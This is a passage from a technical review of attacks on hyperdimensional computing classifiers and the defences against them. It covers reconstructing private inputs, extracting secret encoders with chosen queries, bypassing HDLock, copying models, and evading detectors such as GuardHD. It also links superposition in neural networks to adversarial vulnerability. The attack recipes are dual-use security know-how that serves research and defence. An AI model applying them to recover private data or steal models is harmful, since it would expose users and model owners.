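When brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9. With 10,000 components, each recovered pixel is therefore off by about 0.09, and the digit is easy to read. Khaleghi and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.6 decibels for a reconstructed image, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.07.

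An attacker can remove even this crosstalk. A hypervector with 10,000 components gives 10,000 equations for 784 unknown pixel brightnesses, and solving them by least squares recovers the image exactly, apart from rounding. Khaleghi, Yu and colleagues did this with 5,000 components on five datasets in a later paper, *Private and Efficient Learning with Hyperdimensional Computing*, which also introduces Privé-HDnn, a system for private training.

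Encoders with brightness tables are harder to reverse. The attacker multiplies H by Pᵢ, compares the result with every brightness vector and picks the closest. In these encoders, a black pixel causes as much crosstalk as a white one. With 5,000 components, the crosstalk is about √784/√5,000, or 0.4, while the similarities to the black and white vectors differ by only 1. An attacker could probably improve the result by subtracting the estimated contributions of all the other pixels and decoding again.

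The table gives root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign-only result and the MNIST figure for inner products come from Prive-HD, and the other figures come from the later paper.

| What the attacker sees | Decoding method | Error on MNIST | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection, full values | Least squares | about 0 | about 0 |
| Random projection, full values | Inner products | 0.07 | 0.09 |
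| Value vectors shifted by position | Closest match | – | 0.13 |
| Position and brightness tables | Closest match | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random projection, signs only, 1,000 of 10,000 components removed | Inner products | 0.18 | – |

Digits decoded from the table encoder are still recognisable at an error of 0.23. Decoding takes less than 2 milliseconds per input for any of these encoders.

### Which encoders resist reconstruction

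Keeping only the signs of a query hypervector modestly protects the input. In Prive-HD, it raised the mean squared error of the reconstruction by a factor of 2.36, so the typical error grew by about half. Accuracy fell by 0.85% on average. Removing components as well hid more of the input. The speech and face models could lose up to 6,000 of their 10,000 components with little effect on accuracy, but the MNIST model could not.

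These errors are for one simple decoder, and a better one might recover images more accurately. The 10,000 signs can hold up to 10,000 bits, while an MNIST image takes up only 6,272. An attacker who knows the projection could search for an image that produces exactly these signs. The search could recover the pattern but not the overall brightness, which doesn't affect the signs.

Privé-HDnn discards more information by dividing the hypervector into blocks of eight components and setting the largest in each block to 1 and the rest to 0. This lowered accuracy by only 0.14% on average and raised the average reconstruction error from about 0 to 0.42.

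That error overstates the protection. All features lie between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for each one would never be off by more than 0.5. The reported errors were about 0.62 for spoken letters and 0.72 for one set of activity data, so the decoder did worse than that constant guess, probably because it returned values on the wrong scale. On MNIST the error was about 0.32, roughly the error of an all-black image. But the classifier still recognised about 95% of the digits from these sparse hypervectors, so they reveal which digit an image shows. Larger blocks hardly changed the error on MNIST, while blocks of 64 lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points.

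Khaleghi and colleagues did not test cosine encoders or trained item memories. A cosine encoder hides some information because many inputs to a cosine give the same output. If its weights are small, however, only one or two of these inputs are plausible for each component, and thousands of components would probably identify the image. Short trained hypervectors should resist recovery better. Those in the smallest THDC model have only 64 binary components, far too few to determine an image, though they usually still reveal the digit.

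### Recovering training examples

If an attacker obtains two copies of a one-pass model, one trained with example x and one without it, subtracting their class sums isolates that example:

C(k) with x − C(k) without x = H(x)

The other class hypervectors don't change, so the attacker also learns the label k. Decoding H(x) then reveals the image. The two copies could be a model before and after an update.

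This works only if the class hypervectors are plain sums. If the program keeps just their signs, removing one of 6,000 examples changes at most about 50 of 10,000 components, which is far too few to decode. Retraining also obscures the difference, because one extra example affects many later corrections.

A single model reveals less about its training data. With the Prive-HD encoder, dividing a class sum by the number of examples gives the encoding of their average, so decoding it gives the average image of the class. PRID, a 2021 attack by Hernández-Cano, Cammarota and Imani, uses these decoded classes to approximate training data. Khaleghi and colleagues write that it starts with a query and replaces some of its features with decoded ones that raise the similarity score. They also cite its reported 51 decibels for decoding random projections on MNIST, an error of about 0.003. According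 to *Lightning Talk*, a short 2023 review by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, PRID proposed two defences, adding noise to the model and rounding its values.

Differential privacy formally limits what such comparisons can reveal. The trainer adds enough random noise that including or leaving out one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small chance of failure. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and ε = 2 allows a factor of about 7.4.

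The noise must be proportional to the largest change that one example can cause. In one-pass training, this is the length of the example's hypervector, which is 2,484 for spoken letters encoded from 617 features into 10,000 components. Prive-HD reduced this to 22.3 by rounding the encodings and removing components. On MNIST, it reported ε = 2 with an accuracy loss of about 1%.

That guarantee doesn't hold for retrained models, and Prive-HD uses retraining to recover accuracy after removing components. In the later paper, Khaleghi and colleagues measured how much leaving out one example changes a model trained over repeated passes. The change was 20 to 43 times as large as the one-pass calculation allows.

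Privé-HDnn instead adds noise to every batch of corrections, which reduces accuracy more. It first extracts features with a neural network trained on public images. At ε = 2, it reached 90.6% accuracy on MNIST and 77.8% on CIFAR-10. The paper gives two different figures for accuracy without privacy on each dataset, 97.8% and 99% on MNIST and 87% and 90% on CIFAR-10. The noise protects the training data but not a query hypervector that a device sends to a server.

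### Learning an unknown encoder

Keeping the item memory secret prevents decoding only until the attacker works it out. Khaleghi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the type of encoder, can choose its inputs and can see the resulting hypervectors. For a random projection, an image with pixel i set to 1 and all others to 0 gives

H = 1 × Pᵢ + 0 = Pᵢ

so 784 such images reveal every position hypervector. Taking signs would not help if the components are already +1 and −1.

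For an encoder with two tables, the attack takes more steps:

1. Set all the pixels to the lowest brightness, then raise them together. Whenever the output changes, the components that changed are those in which the next brightness vector differs from the last.
2. Assume that the first brightness vector consists only of ones, and build the others from the observed changes.
3. Submit images that combine pixels of the lowest and highest brightness, one image for each pixel, and solve the resulting linear equations for the position vectors.

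The tables found this way may differ from the originals, but they encode every image identically. For MNIST, the attack takes roughly 1,000 images.

SecureHD, a 2019 system for training on an untrusted server, gives each device its own shuffled set of vectors. Khaleghi and colleagues argue that keeping such vectors secret does not guarantee privacy, because crafted inputs can reveal them.

An attacker who only intercepts inputs and their hypervectors may learn less than one who can choose the inputs. *A 65-nm Privacy-Preserving Neuromorphic Encoder With 7.13-nJ Efficiency* (2026) simulated an attack on a chip that protects its encoder with a secret fingerprint. The attacker could not reconstruct the signals from 100 leaked pairs. More pairs improved the reconstructions, though they never matched those of an authorised user. But 100 pairs is a small number, since an attacker would need about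 784 to determine all the vectors of even an unprotected linear encoder for 784-pixel images.

### HDLock and the unlabelled item memory

*HDLock* (Duan, Ren and Xu, 2022) considers a device with too little secure memory for the whole model. The device keeps the hypervectors in ordinary memory and hides only the list that matches them to positions and brightnesses. An attacker can read the unlabelled vectors, submit images and observe the encoder's output.

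The brightness vectors are the easiest to label. Neighbouring ones are similar, so the two that differ most must stand for black and white. To tell which is which, the attacker submits a black image, whose output is

sign( Σ Pᵢ ⊙ V(0) ) = V(0) ⊙ sign( Σ Pᵢ )

The sum of all position vectors doesn't depend on their order, so the attacker can calculate the sign of each component of the sum and multiply the output by it. This gives V(0), except in components where the sum is zero.

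The attacker then submits a black image with one white pixel, simulates the output for each of the 784 possible position vectors and keeps the one that fits best. Although one white pixel changes only about 140 of 10,000 components, the correct vector stands out. Repeating this for each pixel takes about 615,000 guesses (784²) instead of a search through every possible ordering.

On an ordinary desktop processor, the attack took 71 minutes for a binary MNIST model and about two and a half hours for the slowest of five datasets. The copied MNIST model classified 79.5% of images correctly, compared with 79.8% for the original.

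HDLock defends against this by building each position vector from L base vectors:

Pᵢ = ρ^k₁(B₁) ⊙ … ⊙ ρ^k_L(B_L)

A secret key records which base vectors each position uses and how far to shift each one. If each position uses L base vectors, with 784 to choose from and 10,000 possible shifts, the number of guesses for all pixels is 784 × (10,000 × 784)^L.

| Protection | Guesses | Extra encoding time |
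|---|---|---|
| None | 6.15 × 10⁵ | – |
| One-layer key | 6.15 × 10⁹ | none |
| Two-layer key | 4.81 × 10¹⁶ | 21% |

The two-layer key thus increases the search effort by more than ten orders of magnitude, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The paper's abstract describes the 21% increase as an increase in latency, but Duan and colleagues measured only the encoding step, so the increase for a complete classification should be smaller.

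However, an attacker who can observe the encoder's output doesn't need the key. HDLock leaves the brightness vectors readable and still encodes an image as Σ Pᵢ ⊙ V(xᵢ). If the encoder returns plain sums, the attacker submits one black image and 784 images with a single white pixel. Subtracting the first output from each of the others gives

Pᵢ ⊙ (V(255) − V(0))

This reveals Pᵢ in the half of the components where black and white differ. In the other half, a graded table has the same value at every brightness, so the output never changes and the attacker can copy those components from the black image's output. The attacker can therefore reproduce the encoder with 785 queries, however many layers the key has.

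An attacker needs more queries if the encoder returns only signs. In random black-and-white images, a pixel's vote in a component matches the output sign about 51.4% of the time. Roughly 20,000 images are enough to detect this excess over 50% and determine nearly every vote. HDLock would still stop an attacker who could read the memory but not observe outputs for chosen inputs.

### Copying a model from its answers

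An attacker who sees only a model's output labels can use them to train a copy. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami and colleagues assume the attacker has real data amounting to 20% of the original training set, or 12,000 images for MNIST. The attacker submits this data to the original model and trains a new model of the same type on the returned labels.

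The hyperdimensional copies agreed with the originals on 85 to 95% of predictions, and their accuracy was 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points lower. Copies of neural networks agreed on 91 to 99% and lost 0.9 to 4.7 points, so hyperdimensional models were not easier to copy in this test. The attacker also had the correct labels and could have trained a model without querying the originals. Poursiami and colleagues do not report how accurate such a model would be, so it is unclear how much the queries helped.

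Poursiami and colleagues cite StealHD, a 2026 study by Ma, Wang and Jiao on stealing hyperdimensional models through their predictions without any data. Copying a model without data can be simple if the classifier uses a random projection without the sign step and returns exact dot products. Each class score is then a weighted sum of pixel values, so an attacker can recover all the weights with 784 images that each have a single lit pixel.

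Encryption can hide part of the model. *EP-HDC* (2025) encrypts the class hypervectors and compares them with queries on the user's device, so the server receives only rounded similarity scores. But the device still handles unencrypted query hypervectors, so a user who can read them could learn the encoder and train new class hypervectors for it.

Hardware can also leak secrets through side channels, such as power consumption. Duan and colleagues cite a 2018 power attack by Zhao and Suh as evidence that physical isolation does not fully protect circuits on programmable chips. That attack did not target a hyperdimensional classifier, so it doesn't show how much such a classifier would leak. An encoder that looks up a stored vector for each brightness level could plausibly reveal pixel values through its pattern of memory accesses.

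### From a copy to a manipulated input

A grey-box attacker who copies the encoder has everything a white-box attacker has except the class hypervectors, and can approximate those by encoding and bundling similar training data. Duan and colleagues warn that someone with the base hypervectors could duplicate a model and use the copy to generate adversarial inputs.

The attacker can then rank pixels by their effect or follow gradients without sending further queries. This saves the most queries when the attacker targets many inputs. Yang and Ren's genetic algorithm often needed thousands of queries for a single image, whereas an attacker needs to extract an encoder only once, which takes 784 queries for a random projection.

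If a device keeps its hypervectors internal and returns only labels, an attacker cannot extract the encoder directly and must use a transfer attack instead. But if outsiders can submit inputs and observe the hypervectors, secret random vectors do not meet Carlini and colleagues' requirement that queries not reveal a secret.

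## Defences and how they were tested

Researchers have tried several ways of protecting hyperdimensional classifiers from altered inputs. They have trained classifiers on adversarial examples, replaced the random vectors, smoothed images before encoding them, and added detectors that reject suspicious images. (Wang and Jiao's check for false labels and HDLock's secret keys guard against other threats.)

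None of these studies reports testing its defence against an attack designed to get around it, although Carlini and colleagues expect such a test. Calculations below without a named source are the author's own.

### Training on adversarial examples

Yang and Ren used their genetic algorithm to make 2,000 adversarial images, 200 for each digit. They added these to the training data and trained the classifier again with the same position and brightness vectors. About half of the 2,000 images still fooled it.

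This is a poor result because the classifier had just trained on those images. One likely reason is that the attacked images make up only about 3% of each digit's training set. Suppose an attacked image has an average similarity of 0.35 to the clean images of its digit and 0.40 to the attacked ones. Adding 200 attacked images then raises its score for the correct digit by less than 0.002.

Such a small rise can correct the label only when the classifier barely got the image wrong, and the clean-up stage of Yang and Ren's attack leaves many such images. Slightly larger changes might have fooled the classifier even after the new training. Yang and Ren acknowledge that an attacker could alter the images further and perhaps succeed.

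To test retraining as a defence, Ma and colleagues randomly split 1,000 adversarial images found by HDTest into two groups, retrained the classifier on the first with correct labels, and attacked it with the second. The attack's success rate fell by more than 20%. But both groups came from an attack on the original classifier, so the test did not show whether new adversarial examples had become harder to find. Running HDTest again on the retrained classifier would have shown this, and would have taken at most about four minutes per 1,000 images.

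Barkam and colleagues retrained their cosine and sine classifier on images made with projected gradient descent (PGD). This improved accuracy under some attacks but not under the saliency-map attack, JSMA. This may be because PGD usually changes most pixels slightly, while JSMA changes a few pixels a lot, so the training images did not resemble those JSMA produces.

None of the three studies gives the accuracy on unaltered images after retraining. Yang and Ren warn that it might fall, as it has in neural networks.

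### New random vectors and ensembles

Yang and Ren also trained a new classifier on the original data with freshly drawn position and brightness vectors. Fewer than 10% of the 2,000 adversarial images fooled it. They suggest training several classifiers and picking one at random for each query, but they did not test this. Ten classifiers would take up about 13 megabytes, compared with 1.3 for one.

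Yang and Ren's search stops just past one classifier's boundary and probably exploits some of the crosstalk in that classifier's random vectors. Drawing new vectors replaces that crosstalk, which may explain the low transfer rate. In HDXplore, classifiers with different random vectors made mostly the same mistakes, but those were mistakes on ordinary digits.

An attacker who expected the classifier to be chosen at random could submit each candidate image several times and minimise the average of the objective. Ten submissions per candidate would raise the median from under 5,000 queries to under 50,000, still within the 100,000 that Yang and Ren allowed. Someone with similar training data could instead build several substitute classifiers and look for changes that fool all of them. Both methods would probably require larger changes to the image, but nobody appears to have measured how much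 larger.

### Filtering the image

Barkam and colleagues' other defence is average pooling, which replaces each small patch of pixels with its average before the program encodes the image. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), pooling raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points on MNIST, 6.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 12.9 on EMNIST. It helped against all three attacks, generally more than retraining did. Barkam and colleagues also mention a gain of 24% under DeepFool. DeepFool stops close to the decision boundary, so even a small change to the image may restore the correct answer.

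Averaging works when the changes within a patch cancel out. Suppose each patch has four pixels, and FGSM raises or lowers each one by ε. If the four directions are independent, the patch's mean changes by only 0.375ε on average.

An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid this loss. The average depends equally on all four pixels, so a gradient calculated through the filter has the same sign for each of them. FGSM then moves all four in the same direction, and the average changes by the full ε. The attacker still loses some freedom, because 784 pixels now act through only 196 averages, but the published gains probably overstate the protection against someone who knows the design.

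Filtering can also remove detail that the classifier needs, such as thin strokes. Barkam and colleagues report neither the patch size nor the effect on unaltered images.

### Detecting adversarial images with GuardHD

Ma and colleagues built a detector called GuardHD and trained it on adversarial images from TestHD. TestHD searches the same way as HDTest, but makes 20 altered copies per round and keeps five. It alters images in six ways: Gaussian noise, random noise, stripes, blurring, erosion (which shrinks bright areas) and dilation (which enlarges them).

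GuardHD adds two hypervectors to the classifier. One bundles the encodings of unaltered images and the other bundles those of adversarial images, regardless of what the images show. The program encodes each input once and uses that encoding both to predict a class and to compare the input with the two added vectors. If the input is closer to the adversarial vector, the program returns "invalid" instead of the class. Ma and colleagues estimate that this adds less than 10% to memory use and running time.

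They report an accuracy above 90%, but this is an average over four datasets. The table gives percentages for the best version, which they trained and tested on images from both black-box and grey-box searches. The last column is an estimate of the share of unaltered images that GuardHD rejects, calculated from the other three figures on the assumption that they all describe the same test images.

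| Dataset | Accuracy | Adversarial images caught | Rejected images that were adversarial | Unaltered images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6 | 90.6 | 97.0 | about 1 |
| Medical scans of six types | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.4 | about 0.5 |
| Faces with or without a mask | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.3 | about 19 |
| Pictures with or without a face | 87.7 | 91.9 | 85.7 | about 17 |

Ma and colleagues describe the effect on the original model as small. That is reasonable for the first two datasets, but for faces the detector rejects more than one in six genuine photographs, which is a substantial drawback. These rejections matter even more when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector for faces would raise about 180 false alarms for every attack it caught.

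The simplest hardware also gets the least protection. When Ma and colleagues stored GuardHD's two hypervectors as binary values, its accuracy fell below 70%.

A classifier retrained on adversarial images labelled 40 to 60% of new ones correctly, while GuardHD caught more than 80%. These figures measure different things, because the retrained classifier has to give the right label, whereas GuardHD only refuses to answer. The comparison also leaves out GuardHD's false alarms.

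Ma and colleagues tested whether GuardHD detects unfamiliar attacks by training it on images from one kind of search and testing it on images from the other. Its accuracy was between 85.6% and 94.5%. But both searches make the same six kinds of change and differ only in how they choose which copies to keep. A harder test would leave out one kind of change during training, or use images from Yang and Ren's attack, which sometimes altered only nine pixels.

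The paper describes no attack on the detector itself. An attacker could modify TestHD to discard every altered copy labelled "invalid" and continue until one is assigned a wrong class. On MNIST, about 9% of adversarial images already pass the detector. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, ten adversarial versions of the same digit would give a 63% chance that at least one passed. A grey-box attacker could do better by also favouring copies that are similar to the vector for unaltered images.

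### A distance within which the answer cannot change

Unlike these defences, a certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the model's answer. The robustness measure that Yeung and colleagues published in 2025 comes close to providing such a guarantee for hyperdimensional classifiers.

For two classes, A and B, the measure starts from the difference between their scores:

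r(x) = (C(A) − C(B)) · H(x)

As mentioned earlier, dividing this difference by a limit L on its slope gives a distance within which the answer cannot change:

guaranteed distance = |r(x)| / L

This formula does not depend on the noise being random, so it also holds for changes chosen by an attacker, provided that L is at least the steepest slope of r.

Yeung and colleagues' more cautious limit, which they derive from the encoder, is

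L = α ‖C(A) − C(B)‖

Here α is the encoder's steepest slope, the greatest distance a hypervector can move per unit of change in the input. The measure requires α to be finite. It is not finite for encoders that end with a sign step when inputs can vary continuously, because an arbitrarily small change can flip a component from +1 to −1. Yeung and colleagues outline an extension to binary models but leave the details to future work.

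The tested encoder multiplies the image by random weights M and turns each result into an angle, so each component is a point on a circle. If the weights are normally distributed, the similarity approximates a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, and α is approximately 1/ℓ. Increasing the variance of the weights reduces ℓ and makes the encoder steeper, which shortens the guaranteed distance for the same score difference.

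The measure as calculated in the paper is weaker than a certificate, because Yeung and colleagues search numerically for the steepest slope and may miss it. If they do, L will be too small and the stated distance too long. They say that their values do not strictly guarantee the distance, though they expect the cautious version to come close.

For this encoder, an exact calculation can replace the search. Two points on the unit circle are never farther apart than the difference between their angles, so α cannot exceed the largest factor by which M stretches any vector, divided by √D. Standard software can calculate that factor, M's largest singular value. With 784 pixels and 10,000 components, α is about 1.28/ℓ, so the strict distance is about 22% shorter than one based on 1/ℓ. This bound would certify every change within that L2 distance if used with the actual class hypervectors. For more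 than two classes, the program would calculate a distance for each rival class and take the smallest.

### Tuning the encoder

Yeung and colleagues used the measure to choose the variance of the encoder's weights. They trained a model with 10,000 components to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart, and adjusted the variance to increase the average guaranteed distance. As the average rose, accuracy on the training images fell, while accuracy on the test images first rose and then fell.

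They then added random noise to the images. Accuracy on noisy training images fell more slowly in models with a higher average. Accuracy on noisy test images showed no clear trend, although it stayed nearly constant in the model with the highest average. They did not attack any of the models, and an average can rise while some images remain easy to attack.

The guaranteed distance can increase even when the boundary has not moved. In the two-pixel classifier described earlier, A's training image is 0.36 from the boundary, but the cautious formula guarantees only 0.28. Halving the encoder's weights raises the guaranteed distance to 0.34 without moving the boundary, so the formula becomes more accurate but the classifier is no harder to fool. Measuring how much of the gain on digits was real would require running the same attack before and after tuning.

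### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a way of certifying almost any classifier. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe it, the certified L2 distance is

distance = (s/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

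where s is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share, p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.32.

| | Yeung and colleagues' measure with an exact α | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | must have a finite steepest slope | any |
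| Classifications per input | one | many |
| Guarantee | certain | holds with a chosen level of confidence |
| What it covers | the original classifier | the majority vote over noisy copies |

Smoothing would therefore also work for brightness tables and binary components, but it would be slower. Parikh and colleagues' chip takes 0.09 milliseconds per digit, so 10,000 noisy copies would take about 0.9 seconds.

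The classifier must also remain accurate under the added noise. Kusari's pixel encoder classified only 9.8% of digits correctly when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and it mostly gave the same few answers. Smoothing such a model could certify large distances around wrong labels. Cullen and colleagues make a similar point with a classifier that always returns the same class. It receives a certificate for every input, although most of its answers are wrong.

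A certificate also cannot show that an input is genuine. In the two-pixel example, FGSM moved the image (0.45, 0.65) to (0.55, 0.55), which changed the answer from A to B. The cautious formula gives both images a guaranteed distance of 0.067, so the second certificate protects the attacker's wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who see certificates can use them to guide their search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

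As of October 2026, no published defence appears to provide a strict certificate for the inputs of a standard hyperdimensional classifier. The closest is Yang, Duan and colleagues' 2023 work on certified robustness, which concerns models with much shorter, trained vectors.

### Prediction sets

A classifier can also express doubt by returning several possible labels or none. In the system that Liang, Poursiami and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalHDC*, propose, the owner chooses how often the returned set must contain the correct label, for example 95% of the time. The method works with any encoder or training rule:

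1. Set aside some labelled examples for calibration and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Give each calibration example a score for its correct class. The score is −s²/Σs, where s is its similarity to that class on a scale from 0 to 1 and Σs is the sum of its similarities to all classes. A lower score means a better fit.
3. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 95%, take the 95th lowest score as the threshold.
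4. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

For example, if an input has similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 to three classes, its scores are −0.32, −0.18 and −0.18. With a threshold of −0.25, the program returns only the first class. An input with a similarity of 0.3 to every class scores −0.10 for each, so the program returns an empty set and can refer the case to a person.

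The table gives the results for this score. "Languages" refers to European languages identified from text. The last column shows how well the score separates normal inputs from inputs in classes that were absent in training, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Accuracy of the ordinary classifier | Target | Sets with the correct label | Average labels per set | Separation of unknown classes |
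|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.2% | 95% | 95.0% | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Languages | 95.3% | 99% | 99.0% | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| Spoken letters | 88.9% | 98% | 98.0% | 5.4 | 0.78 |

The sets met their targets, but a set of five letters is often of little use. Liang and colleagues present the empty set as a possible sign of an adversarial input. However, their main tests use unusual inputs that were not chosen to mislead the model: unknown classes and, in an experiment on rats' brain activity, recordings from a different behaviour.

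The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's score for its correct class is then equally likely to take any place among the 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds on average over such inputs, not for each input separately.

An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the input after the owner has set the threshold. In the example above, changing the similarities from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 makes the program return a single wrong label, with no indication of uncertainty. The attacker has to make the correct class fit badly and the wrong one fit well, because doing only the first may leave the set empty. Both scores depend on the same similarities, so the attacker can do both with the usual gradient or query methods.

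If the attacker could change clean inputs by only a limited distance, the owner could restore the guarantee by raising the threshold. With a plain similarity score and class vectors of length 1, a change of size ε raises the score for the correct class by at most αε, where α is again the encoder's steepest slope. Raising the threshold by αε would therefore keep the 95% guarantee against every attack up to that size, but the sets would contain more labels.

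## Neural networks that store overlapping features

Ordinary neural networks may also store information in nearly orthogonal directions, and since 2022 several studies have tested whether this makes them easier to attack. If overlap between stored vectors causes adversarial examples in these networks, it could also cause them in hyperdimensional classifiers. Calculations below without a named source are the author's own.

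### More features than dimensions

A layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, one per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of these numbers. The layer's output is then a sum of directions wᵢ, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ of its feature:

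h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

A layer with m neurons can have at most m orthogonal directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than m features by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. This would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated features.

The sum resembles a bundle, and Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) describe hyperdimensional computing as "computing in superposition". But a network learns its directions, so training can assign perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. Usually only a few features are active at once in a network, whereas the hypervector of a digit always combines 784 pixel products. A network can also remove weak crosstalk with a nonlinear step, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a negative constant, called a bias, before this step also removes small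 positive numbers.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each pair has a cosine of −0.5. To read out feature 1, the network takes the dot product of h and w₁, which gives

readout 1 = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The other two readouts have the same form. The ReLU restores the features perfectly when only one is active, but not when several are:

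| Feature strengths | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

An attacker can exploit the overlap by changing features 2 and 3. If feature 1 has a strength of 0.3 and the others are at zero, raising each of the others by 0.1 lowers readout 1 to 0.2, although feature 1 has not changed.

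The effect grows with the number of overlapping features. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who changes each of the others by 0.02, up or down to match the sign of its cosine, raises the readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only 0.02, so a bias of −0.1 would remove the random crosstalk but not the attacker's. Gorton and Lewis (2025) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat this at every layer, so the errors accumulate.

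When n features share m dimensions evenly, a change with L2 norm ε can shift a readout by up to ε√(n/m). For the three features above, the maximum shift is 1.22ε, compared with ε if they were orthogonal.

### Changing superposition to see whether robustness changes

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

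The columns of the weight matrix W are the feature directions, and the vector b holds the biases. "Toy Models of Superposition" controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

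Elhage and colleagues then attacked larger networks of this kind with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time, which masked the gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

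Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked them with a little random noise followed by one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the amount of superposition and the arrangement of the feature directions.

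Changing the sparsity also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, so the experiment would underestimate the effect. Still, both studies changed superposition only indirectly.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap between features by changing the number of classes per dimension. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct answer after an attack and count only input changes that caused an error without changing the correct class.

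The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network classified correctly under an attack with ε = 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes alone cannot explain the whole pattern, although more classes could make the task harder even without overlap. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with only eight classes in two dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

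Stevinson and colleagues also compared successful attacks with the best direction in theory. If E is the matrix that compresses the input, and w(A) and w(B) are the directions that read out classes A and B, the most efficient way to turn A into B is

change ∝ Eᵀ(w(B) − w(A))

The attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because gradient attacks on a linear model should find roughly this direction whether or not the features overlap.

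The results for image classifiers were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer before the final scores. They attacked these networks by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
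|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but the network remained almost as easy to fool. Overlap did affect the form of the attacks. The correlation between their side effects on the other eight classes and the overlaps between class directions was 0.89 in the narrowest network and 0.16 in the widest.

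Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with clean accuracy in the narrower networks, while accuracy under attack was low throughout. They take this as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the same figures suggest overlap between the final class directions is not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, which the experiment did not control. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

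### Changing robustness to see whether superposition changes

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried the reverse experiment, training on adversarial examples (adversarial training), and found that it reduced superposition. But to eliminate superposition entirely, they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

Gorton and Lewis trained their small networks on equal parts clean and attacked data. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training probably helps in other ways too.

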